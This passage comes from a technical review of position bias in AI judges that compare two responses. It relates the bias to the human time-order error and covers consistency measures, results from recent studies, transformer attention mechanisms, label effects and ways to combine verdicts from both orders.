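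*AgentLens* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to comparisons of coding agents and concludes that order effects are secondary in its aggregate scores. An average b close to zero is weaker evidence than it may seem, because positive and negative values for different pairs cancel, as they do in the first-slot choice rate.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First-slot choice rate | Share of verdicts for the first slot, over both orders | Opposite biases on different pairs |
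| Reversal rate | Share of pairs whose winner changes with the order | Direction, one-sided ties and shifts too small to change the winner |
| Position consistency | Share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders | Direction, and shifts too small to change the verdict |
| Split into stable, positional and one-sided choices | Whether verdicts follow the response, follow the slot or appear in only one order | Size of the shift, and whether a change was random |

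### Results from 2023 to 2026

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, popularized AI judges. It reported how often each judge gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped, and how often it favored the first or the second answer. Most of the judges favored the first. According to Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Wang and colleagues catalogued position bias and other biases in 2023, and proposed a calibration method that swaps the responses.

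Order effects remain common in recent tests. In *PRIMEAPE*, bias toward the first position was strongest for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also varied by criterion, and the average position score was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness. *FiRE* (2026), which tests judges of machine translation, found average position consistency of 66% to 67%, depending on the criterion, for translations from English into Chinese.

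Judges vary widely around these averages. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had computer science researchers compare research proposals written by AI systems, then tested how well AI judges reproduced these experts' preferences. They gave each of 11 judges 500 comparisons, in both orders, and allowed ties. The table shows six of them. Accuracy is agreement with the experts on overall quality, with half a point when the experts called a tie.

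| Judge | Position consistency | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.5% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.6% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.8% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.3% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% |

When the two responses were swapped, GPT-4o changed its verdict on more than half of the comparisons, but its accuracy fell by less than two points. Even a badly biased judge would be expected to have similar accuracy in both orders, because the experts preferred the response in each position about equally often. A judge that always picked the first response would be right about half the time in either order. Similar accuracy in both orders is therefore not evidence that order doesn't matter.

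The same figures give a rough estimate of each judge's accuracy on its stable pairs, where its verdict was the same in both orders. If every change of verdict was a full reversal, GPT-4o scored 50% on the pairs where its verdict changed, because it was right in one order and wrong in the other. To reach its overall average of about 62%, it must have agreed with the experts on about 76% of its stable pairs. The same calculation gives 68% for Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o's stable pairs were probably easier, so its higher figure doesn't make it the better judge.

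*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports the same kind of contrast directly. For four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference answers, the first verdict matched the reference on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of pairs that reversed. The second range is close to 50% largely for the arithmetical reason just given. More surprisingly, a simple linear classifier could partly predict reversals, before the swapped comparison was run, from the judge's internal activations just before the first verdict. It did so better than a baseline without access to those activations.

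Tests of AI judges lag behind the models. Norman and colleagues included the frontier models of April 2026, but even papers from November 2026, such as *PRIMEAPE*, base some of their averages on much older and smaller judges. Those averages are a poor guide to the newest models. *The Format is the Filter* cites earlier estimates ranging from at most 0.04 for frontier judges to above 0.10 for some judges in production.

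### The gap in quality

Shi and colleagues found that position bias varies with how much the responses differ in quality, and that different models favor different positions. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that, in their results, GPT-4 tended to favor the first position and ChatGPT the second.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of difficulty with a test called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality. Feng and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent whenever the judge's result changed with the order, including when it picked a winner in one order and declared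 a tie in the other. They tested 13 judges, six of which are shown in the table.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

Every judge was much less consistent on the hard pairs. A constant advantage for one slot would produce this pattern, but so would random variation, because both matter most in close comparisons. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes both. They ran the judges at their default temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

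Two judges each ran SAGE ten times, and their overall scores barely changed. This shows that the scores are repeatable, but not that the individual verdicts are, because each score averages 9,750 pairs and random changes in so many verdicts would largely even out. Noise alone can reverse at most half of all forced choices, but SAGE allows ties, so even the highest rates of changed verdicts, such as 57%, could include a lot of noise.

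For comparison, 20 graduate students judged answers to 50 of the questions and were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These rates include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any order effect, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people to prevent anyone from remembering an earlier answer.

Difficulty and order sensitivity don't always go together. In *FiRE*, judges agreed less with human annotators on hard cases, and order sensitivity could not fully explain the difference. The paper describes the two problems as partly independent.

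How a judge reasons also seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. In *FiRE*, models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were generally more consistent than others. Feng and colleagues likewise found that gpt-oss-120b improved when they raised its reasoning effort. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with and without a request to write out the reasoning first. It measured the average difference between the judgments from the two orders, and the average squared difference, which gives large differences more weight. Leaving out the written reasoning always lowered the squared measure, even where it raised the plain average. The judge therefore had fewer extreme changes but sometimes more change overall, a distinction that a reversal rate would not show.

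### Identical and equally good responses

The cleanest laboratory test for a time-order error uses two equal stimuli. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports two versions of this test on AI judges. The title refers to the small signal that a light detector produces in complete darkness. For an AI judge, "dark current" is the rate at which it names a winner when neither response is better.

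The first test gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B pairs of empty answers, pairs of answers containing only blank space, and pairs of identical text answers. The prompt allowed the judges to call a tie. Across all three kinds of input, Llama named a winner in 80 of 120 trials, a dark current of 0.667, while the two Qwen models never named one.

The pooled rate doesn't show which inputs produced Llama's false winners. Preferring one of two identical texts would be more worrying than choosing between two empty answers, because two empty answers are unlikely to occur in a real evaluation.

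The second test used answers of equal quality but different wording. For each of ten tasks, Usami and colleagues drew up a checklist of required elements and wrote answers that contained the same elements in different words. This gave 60 pairs, which each judge saw in both orders. The reported rates correspond to these numbers of pairs:

| Judge | Same response in both orders (stable) | Same slot in both orders (positional) | Winner in one order, tie in the other (one-sided) | Tie in both orders |
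|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model behaved differently, although both named a winner almost every time and would look about equally bad on a simple count of false preferences. Llama's verdicts followed the slot on 58 of the 60 pairs, too many to plausibly be random choice. The smaller Qwen model had never named a winner between identical texts, but it reversed its verdict on 32 of the 60 pairs when only the wording differed. So when ties are allowed, a judge can pass a test with exact duplicates and still be inconsistent on equally good answers.

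Usami and colleagues interpret the results for Qwen2.5-14B as a mixture of position bias and a stable preference for certain wordings, but random choice could also explain the counts. A judge that picked a winner at random on every trial would choose the same response on about 30 pairs and the same slot on about 30, close to the observed 27 and 32. Repeating the trials in the same order would help separate these explanations, as would checking whether the 32 same-slot choices favored one slot. Even a stable preference might not be an error, since users may care about wording that the checklist doesn't cover.

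One-sided choices matter most for Qwen2.5-32B. It chose the same slot in both orders on 5 pairs (8%), but its verdict changed in some way on 26 pairs (43%) when the order was swapped. A stricter instruction about ties removed all of its false preferences but also made it less sensitive.

Usami and colleagues also compared answers that differed by one to five checklist elements. Llama chose the better answer on 61% of trials when the difference was one element and on all 20 trials when it was five. The same judge can therefore choose mostly by position when the answers are equal and still be accurate when the gap is large, as the difference model predicts for a fixed slot advantage. This evidence is more direct than a comparison of easy and hard benchmarks because the researchers controlled the gap, but it comes from short synthetic answers and only three judges.

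### Judges that favor different slots

A reversal rate depends on the test set as well as on the judge. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, instead estimate a position parameter β for each judge with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. If θ is the preference for response A over response B, the log-odds that A beats B, leaving ties aside, are

2θ + 2β with A first, and 2θ − 2β with B first

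The sum of the two gives θ and the difference gives β. With only one order, an analyst can add any amount to θ and subtract it from β without changing the prediction, and so cannot separate a preference for the response from a preference for its slot. A positive β favors the first slot. The γ used earlier for the first slot's log-odds advantage equals 2β.

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings. They used a temperature of 0 and asked each judge to answer with only A, B or C, where C meant a tie. The last column below converts β into the probability that the judge picks the second of two equally good summaries when it doesn't call a tie.

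| Judge | First slot in both orders | Second slot in both orders | Estimated β | Second slot wins between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 pairs | 68 pairs | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 pairs | 273 pairs | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 pair | 794 pairs | −2.35 | 99% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance, and at this temperature random sampling should account for little of the variation. The exact values of β are less certain because the method may underestimate strong biases. In a simulation where a biased judge's true β was 2.0, it estimated 1.40. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that combining judges lets their opposing order effects cancel. That could work in other panels, but in this one all three estimates show a bias toward the second slot.

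GPT-4o-mini's preference for the second slot conflicts with Yagubyan's report that the model favored the first. Yagubyan used 29 questions from ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. The judge compared each pair 50 times in randomized order at a temperature of 1.0. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Response A won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a significant bias toward the first position (p = 0.024). With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 of 29, which was not significant.

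The task, temperature and prompt all differed between the two studies, and any of them could matter. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict changed on 2 of 10 questions. A more basic problem with the comparison is that Yagubyan's paper uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the response written by GPT-4o-mini. If the order was random, these can't always be the same response.

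On the median question, 96% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts agreed with one another. If A means the first slot, the judge kept choosing the same slot while the responses in it changed at random, so it practically ignored their content. That is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' data, in which GPT-4o-mini chose the same slot in both orders on only 30% of pairs. If A means GPT-4o-mini's own response, the high agreement suggests that order hardly mattered, and the 72% is how often the judge preferred its own response.

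Yagubyan acknowledges that such self-preference could partly explain the result. That explanation fits the second reading better, because random ordering would spread any self-preference evenly across the two slots. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini favors the first slot. The evidence for a second-slot preference is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues judged every pair in both orders and tracked which summary was which. However, it covers only one task and one prompt.

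## How far position bias resembles time-order error

Position bias and time-order error are alike in form if the same equation describes both, and alike in cause if similar processes produce them. Form matters more for a statistical correction, which only has to describe how the order effect varies from pair to pair. Cause matters to developers who want to change the judge or know whether a correction will still work with a new judge model or prompt.

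### Three accounts of a judge's order effect

A judge's order effect could take three forms found in the human models: a fixed preference for one slot, unequal weights for the two slots, or uneven guessing when the judge is undecided. We can compare these forms using the log-odds that response i beats response j, measured once with i in the first slot and once with i in the second. Subtracting the second value from the first and halving the result gives the order effect for that pair, which is positive when the judge favors the first slot.

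A fixed preference b, the order term written γ earlier, raises i's log-odds when i comes first and lowers them by the same amount when i comes second:

i first: s_i − s_j + b

i second: s_i − s_j − b

Half the difference is b for every pair, however good the responses are and however far apart.

With unequal weights, the judge multiplies the score of the first response by w₁ and the score of the second by w₂:

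i first: w₁s_i − w₂s_j + b

i second: w₂s_i − w₁s_j − b

Half the difference is now

b + (w₁ − w₂)(s_i + s_j)/2

The order effect therefore depends on the average quality of the pair. If the second slot has more weight, the judge favors that slot more when both responses are excellent than when both are poor. This is the sensation weighting formula with the reference levels included in b. The order effect disappears when the average quality equals −b/(w₁ − w₂) and changes sign beyond that point, as it does in people around their reference level.

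Under the guessing account, the judge is undecided on a share u of trials, and in those trials answers "first" with probability g. Moving a response from the second slot to the first raises its chance of winning by u(2g − 1). With the earlier figures for an undecided observer, u = 30% and g = 80%, the increase is 18 percentage points. A judge is rarely undecided when one response is clearly better, so the effect on the probabilities shrinks as the quality gap grows.

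### Why close pairs cannot settle the question

The best-documented fact about position bias is that it is stronger in close comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on two benchmarks and found that consistency depended strongly on the gap in quality between the responses. All three accounts predict this pattern, so it is not specific evidence of guessing. In the table, which uses invented settings, the three accounts give practically the same results.

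| Account | Equal responses: wins from first / second slot | Response better by 3: wins from first / second slot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, b = 0.5 | 62% / 38% | 97% / 92% |
| Weights of 1.2 and 0.8, b = 0, average quality 1.25 | 62% / 38% | 97% / 92% |
| Undecided on 29% of trials with equal responses and 6% with a gap of 3, guessing "first" 92% of the time | 62% / 38% | 97% / 92% |

Moving a response out of the favored slot lowers its chance of being chosen by 24 percentage points when the two responses are equally good, but by only 5 when it is far better. If the judge's preference for one slot is fixed, the shift in log-odds is the same in both cases. The second drop is smaller because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 100%.

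Shi and colleagues had no outside measure of quality, so they measured the gap using the judges' own verdicts. They calculated a model's win rate by counting each consistent win as one and each tie or reversal as a half, and defined the gap as the distance of this rate from 50%. Suppose a model's answers are better than the baseline's on 80 of 100 questions. A perfectly consistent judge gives it a gap of 30 points. If the judge reverses on 40% of the wins and 40% of the losses, the model keeps 48 wins and gets 20 more from the 40 reversals, and the gap shrinks to 18 points. Reversals thus reduce the measured gap even when quality stays the same, which automatically produces part of the correlation. The tests with controlled gaps described earlier don't have this problem, but they can't distinguish between the three accounts either.

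### A regression that could separate them

A better test holds the gap constant and varies the overall quality of the pair. The next table again uses invented numbers, and the gap is always 1. Judge X has a fixed preference of 0.5. Judge Y has the same fixed preference, but gives the first response a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 1.1.

| Scores | Average quality | X: order effect | Y: better response wins from first slot | Y: better response wins from second slot | Y: order effect |
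|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 and −2.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 87% | 52% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 0.5 |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 71% | 0.1 |

The two judges behave identically on middling pairs, so a test set of such pairs could not distinguish them. But Judge Y's order effect is large for poor responses and almost absent for good ones. Regressing the order effect on average quality would give a slope of zero for Judge X and −0.2 (w₁ − w₂) for Judge Y, with an intercept of b in both cases.

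An equivalent method is to use the two responses' scores to predict whether the first response wins, with coefficient w₁ on the first response's score and w₂ on the second's. One could test a judge for a Type B effect this way. If one response is a fixed standard and the other varies, w₁ is the slope when the varied response comes first, and w₂ is the slope when it comes second. Shi and colleagues' data already had this structure, because they compared every model on a benchmark with the same baseline, in both orders.

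The regression needs more than one verdict per order, since a single verdict shows only the sign of the log-odds. An evaluator would have to read the judge's probabilities or repeat each comparison many times. The regression also needs quality scores, which could come from human ratings or, if every response appears in several pairs, from the judge's own log-odds. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels b and leaves the gap times the average weight.

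An uneven rating scale can't create a false slope, because with equal weights the scores cancel out of the order effect whatever the scale. Errors in the scores would make a real slope look flatter. A false slope could appear if the judge were less decisive about poor responses, since that would shrink b along with everything else. But lower decisiveness could not make the order effect change sign, so a change of sign would be the most convincing evidence of a real slope.

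A search of work published up to December 2026 found no study of AI judges that fits separate slopes for the two slots or varies overall quality while holding the quality gap fixed. A study could use the checklists that Usami and colleagues used to control quality, and have a judge compare answers with five and four of the required elements, then answers with two and one.

Published models assume the constant form instead. *DIAL* and Zhang and colleagues give each judge one order term, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* combines a shared term with a deviation for each judge. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar model to 65,208 judgments from four datasets. Adding an order term for each judge reduced the error in predicting unseen judgments by 14% to 23%, more than adding response length or a preference for the judge's own model family did. A constant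 is therefore a useful first approximation, but the comparison doesn't show that the weights are equal, because the alternative model had no order term.

There is good evidence that one constant per judge is too simple. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark with known better responses, placing the better response always first or always second. Llama-3-8B was right on 80.3% of reasoning questions when the better response came first and 66.0% when it came second. Over the whole benchmark, it was right 67.5% and 66.3% of the time, respectively. The overall gap is much smaller, so the judge must have leaned toward the second slot on the other kinds of question. Shi and colleagues also found that the same judge often favored different slots on different tasks.

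Unequal weights could explain this if the tasks differ in overall quality, but so could a fixed preference that depends on the task. That preference may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested each wording of the instructions in both orders and repeated each combination. Their analysis has a separate component for changes in the order effect between wordings. The order effect can change in this way even if the average verdict over both orders is the same for every wording.

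### Ties and identical responses

The regression separates unequal weights from the other two accounts, but it can't easily separate guessing from a fixed preference. If the judge's noise follows the logistic curve, the guessing judge in the first table has an order effect of 0.50 for equal responses and 0.49 for a gap of 3. As the gap grows, undecided trials and losses by the better response become rarer at nearly the same rate, so uneven guessing looks like a constant on the log-odds scale.

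Letting the judge call a tie provides a better test. If the order effect comes from guessing when the judge is undecided, those guesses should become ties, and the remaining verdicts should favor neither slot. A fixed preference for one slot, or unequal weighting of the two responses, would still bias the remaining verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't show how often a judge was undecided. Suppose a judge picks A on 60% of trials and B on 40%. It could have a real preference on every trial. It could also see a tie on half the trials, prefer A on 30% and B on 20%, and pick A in 60% of the ties, which would produce the same data.

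The results with ties allowed are evidence against guessing as a general explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second slot even though it could have called a tie. Llama-3.1-8B chose by slot on nearly all of Usami and colleagues' equally good pairs and never called a tie on them, although it called one on all 40 trials with identical texts. All 80 of its false winners on the duplicate test came from the empty and blank answers. These results don't rule out guessing, because a judge may still avoid ties when it is undecided between two different texts.

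People show a time-order error even when two stimuli are physically equal, as with Fechner's weights, but AI judges usually recognize a tie between identical texts. In another test, Usami and colleagues paired each of 102 answers from RewardBench 2 with its own copy. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B called a tie every time. Under neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b named a winner in 2 of the 102 pairs.

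Part of the difference comes from the task, since laboratory experiments usually force a choice. The judge also has information that a person lacks. Two equal weights produce slightly different sensations, so the person can't tell that they are equal, whereas a judge receives identical words and can match them one by one. Recognizing a copy doesn't require judging quality, which may be why Qwen2.5-14B could pass the test with identical texts and still be inconsistent on reworded ones.

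A closer equivalent of Fechner's experiment would force the judge to choose between two equally good responses and record the probability of each choice. When both responses have the same score s, the log-odds of choosing the first are b + (w₁ − w₂)s, so the simplest version of the deciding test would compare pairs of equally good responses with pairs of equally bad ones. The responses in each pair should differ in wording so that the judge can't treat them as copies.

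### One-directional attention and position encoding

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, but in most language models only from earlier ones. The judge can therefore draw on the first response when it processes the second, but not the reverse.

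Order also affects the result through position encoding, which represents where each token is. The most common method, rotary position encoding, makes the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Wang and colleagues argue that position encoding and the previous mechanism are the only two parts of a transformer through which order can affect the result, because every other operation treats a token the same way regardless of its position.

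One-directional attention tends to favor early text, and the tendency grows with the number of layers. Suppose there are three tokens and each one averages itself with all earlier ones. After one layer, the last token is an equal mix of all three. But the second token is now half first token, so the second layer counts the first token again. After two layers, the last token is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third.

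Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this result. In a model with only one-directional attention, the influence of the first token approaches 100% as the number of layers increases, whatever the text says. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for long texts under simple averaging. If x is a token's position, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, its influence after H layers is proportional to

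(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

After one layer, all positions have equal influence. After two, the first half of the text has 85% of the influence, and after three it has 97%.

Real models are much less extreme because other parts of their design counteract this effect. Residual connections carry each token's information forward unchanged alongside the result of attention, which preserves the influence of recent tokens. Position encoding also often favors nearby tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects and typically obtains a U-shaped curve, in which the beginning and end of a text have more influence than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory with attention alone.

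This work concerns how much each part of a text affects the model's next token. It doesn't test judging, and it can't be used to predict which response will benefit, because a response's place on the U-shaped curve depends on the length of the instructions before it and the text after it. Even if the judge gives more attention to the first response, that should help a good response and hurt a bad one. In the terms used above, this would make the weights unequal, but it wouldn't explain the constant b.

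Experiments show that altering attention affects judges, but not uniformly. Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the two responses, so the judge processed each separately, and left the position encoding unchanged. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

| Judge | Attention between responses | Better response first | Better response second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Normal | 80.3% | 66.0% |
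| Llama-3-8B | Blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Normal | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% |

Blocking attention from the second response to the first turned Llama's 14-point advantage for the first slot into a 23-point advantage for the second. For Qwen, it increased the first slot's advantage from 8 points to 17. Because the two judges moved in opposite directions, the results suggest that this attention doesn't simply favor one slot. Neither model had been trained with this attention blocked, so some of the change may reflect general disruption.

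*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) compared the two sources of order information, position numbers and one-directional attention, by disturbing each in turn. In a long text, changing the position numbers of tokens 400 to 600 by 200 had little effect on the internal signals that track position, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 changed the signals a great deal. One-directional attention therefore seems to be the main source of these signals. The experiment did not measure verdicts on pairs of responses.

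Architecture also can't explain why judges of the same design favor different slots. In Wang and colleagues' tests on all of RewardBench, Qwen1.5-4B was right 29.5% of the time when the better response came first and 76.6% when it came second. The larger Qwen1.5-110B did better when the better response came first, at 87.2%, than when it came second, at 75.7%. In Liu and colleagues' data, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output chose the first response in more than 99% of judgments, while Llama-3-70B only mildly preferred the first slot in Wang and colleagues' tests. The tasks and prompts differed, but the contrast suggests that training largely determines how a model uses the order information its design provides.

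### Labels and slots

Prompts for AI judges usually call the first response A and the second B, so a bias toward the label "A" looks the same as a bias toward the first position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred Response B more than 60% of the time, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. Response B always came second, so the result could reflect a bias toward either the label or the position.

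Swapping labels and slots independently separates the effect of a response's label from the effect of its slot, and gives four prompts for each pair. *CalibraEval* (2024) uses all four to correct AI judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first changes a response's log-odds by −0.2 and carrying the label A changes them by +0.7, with opposite changes for the second slot and the label B. In the usual test, the label moves with the slot, so the order effect is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5. The judge seems to favor the first slot, although it slightly prefers the second and strongly prefers the letter A. Comparing prompts that differ only in their labels would reveal the preference for A.

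Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) tested label preference and position preference separately. It measured sensitivity to labels by reversing the letters while the options stayed in place, and sensitivity to order by moving each option together with its letter. Chujie Zheng and colleagues had concluded that label preference was the larger problem, partly because shuffling the options together with their letters changed the bias little. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling and found that its effect varied too much between models to rule out a preference for position. It then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, and the bias still changed unpredictably.

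*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of option bias as well established but its direction as disputed. It cites an experiment in which Brucks and Toubia varied five features of the prompt, giving 32 versions. GPT-4 chose a single slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions resolved the bias. *GYROval* also reports that removing the option labels lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one multiple-choice benchmark and 7.0 on another, because the model then had to score the full text of each option.

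Another solution is to give the responses arbitrary names that change with each comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this when it asks models to compare jokes, city populations and other items, and it also presents each pair in both orders. Over many comparisons, a preference for any name then favors neither slot.

A preference for a label doesn't depend on what the response says, so it should produce a constant b. A slope of zero in the regression would therefore fit a preference for a label or an answer, while a clear slope would suggest unequal attention to the two responses. This inference isn't certain, because a model could also learn to favor the first slot regardless of quality.

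The nearest human equivalent to an AI judge's preference for a particular label is a habit of giving a particular answer. When psychologists reversed the wording of the question, the time-order error hardly changed, which suggests that such habits play a small part in it. The corresponding test for an AI judge would be to swap only the labels.

### Memory, reference levels and distance

The human explanations rely on imperfect memory. The listener has to compare the second tone with a memory of the first, which may have faded or mixed with earlier tones. An AI judge still has access to the first response when it reaches its verdict. Attention may give that response less influence, but the stored information doesn't decay, so pausing the computation between the two responses would have no effect.

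Judges also lack the running average that the internal reference model describes. If each comparison is a separate call, the previous pair can't affect the present one. Something like a reference level could still come from training, which exposes the model to many texts of varying quality, or from examples in the prompt. Feng, Meng and colleagues found that adding examples made verdicts depend more on position. They weren't testing for reference levels, but a similar experiment could do so by varying the quality of the examples. If examples of excellent responses changed the order effect in one direction and examples of poor responses changed it in the other, the result would resemble the shift that Hellström and colleagues produced by mixing standards.

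Noise is also part of human perception, and an experimenter can't switch it off, whereas a judge's noise depends on its temperature setting. In a judge that answers immediately, the log-odds are divided by the temperature before the model picks an answer. A temperature of 0.5 therefore doubles the effects of both quality and order, which makes the psychometric curve steeper but leaves the point of subjective equality unchanged. At a temperature of 0, random variation almost disappears. When Feng, Meng and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B, their measure of variation between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006. In another comparison, the main source of disagreement differed between models. Variation between calls made up 76% of all disagreement for a Qwen model and 88% for a GPT-OSS model, while order was the largest source for Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku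 4.5.

The delay between stimuli roughly corresponds to the amount of text between responses. In Hellström's original loudness experiment, the first tone had more weight when the tones were brief and close together. For an AI judge, the relevant distance is in tokens. ALiBi, a position encoding, lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount for every token of distance. The second response comes between the first response and the verdict, so lengthening it moves the first response further from the verdict.

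In Shi and colleagues' regression, length only weakly affected position bias. But they used average lengths and didn't vary them experimentally, so the regression may not have separated the effect of distance from the effects of longer answers and harder questions. A direct test would insert neutral text of different lengths between two unchanged responses and repeat the regression on overall quality. If more text reduced w₁ and left w₂ unchanged, distance would affect the judge much as fading memory affects a person. If it changed only b, the judge would favor one slot more without giving less weight to the first response.

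## Presenting each pair in both orders

An evaluator can correct for an order effect without knowing its cause, by controlling which response comes first. The evaluator can either randomize the order and collect one verdict per pair, or present every pair twice, once in each order, and combine the verdicts.

### One order per pair or both

In the earlier example of two equally good chatbots and 200 questions, each chatbot came first on exactly 100. If a coin toss decides the order for each question instead, the split is rarely that even. A typical split is 107 to 93, which is enough to give the chatbot that comes first more often about 104 wins.

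Neither kind of assignment corrects the individual verdicts, and with one verdict per pair the evaluator can't calculate a reversal rate.

Judging both orders solves these problems but doubles the cost, and for a total it isn't always the best use of the money. With 400 calls, an evaluator could judge 200 questions in both orders, or 400 questions with each chatbot first on half of them. The second plan covers more questions, and the first gives a more precise total only if the order effect varies more from question to question than the chatbots' average chance of winning does. Judging both orders is worth the cost mainly when each pair's result matters, as it does for training labels, or when the evaluator wants to measure the order effect itself.

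### Four ways to combine two verdicts

The pair from the first section shows how much the result depends on how the two verdicts are combined. Response A is better by 1 and the first slot adds 1.5 to a response's score, so A wins with probability 0.924 from the first slot and 0.378 from the second. A judge with no order effect would choose A with probability 0.731. The table assumes the two calls are independent.

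| Rule | Result | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | A wins with probability 0.651 | 0.62 |
| Average the log-odds | A wins with probability 0.731 | 1.00 |
| Call disagreements ties | A wins 35%, B wins 5%, 60% are ties | 0.62, if a tie counts as half a win |
| Drop disagreements | A wins 88% of the remaining pairs | 2.00 |

Averaging the probabilities shrinks the gap by an amount that depends on the slot advantage. The gap of 1 would come out as 0.94 with a slot advantage of 0.5, and as 0.20 with an advantage of 3. Large gaps shrink by a smaller proportion. With a slot advantage of 1.5, for example, a gap of 4 comes out as 3.2. Because the proportion varies, no single rescaling can correct the results, and scores fitted to them can put items in the wrong order.

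Averaging the log-odds, 2.5 and −0.5, gives the true gap. Averaging the probabilities instead always picks the same winner, which is the response that does better from the first slot. Here that is A, with 0.924 against B's 0.622. The choice of average therefore matters only to someone who needs the margin.

The tie rule produces so many ties because the two verdicts agree only if A wins twice, with probability 0.924 × 0.378 = 0.349, or B wins twice, with probability 0.076 × 0.622 = 0.047. If each tie counts as half a win, A's expected score is 0.349 + 0.302 = 0.651. This equals the average probability, so the tie rule shrinks the gap by the same amount as averaging does. It also keeps less information about each pair, because every result is a win, a tie or a loss.

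Dropping the ties leaves 40% of the pairs. The odds that A rather than B wins twice are the product of A's odds in the two orders, so the log-odds add to 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The slot advantage cancels in this sum, but the gap between the responses is counted twice, so the evaluator has to halve the result to get back to 1.

### Pooled orders and the difference limen

Psychophysicists have the same problem with averaged probabilities when they pool the two orders and fit one psychometric curve to all the trials. Ulrich and Vorberg warned in 2009 that this pooling can seriously distort the difference limen, according to *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011).

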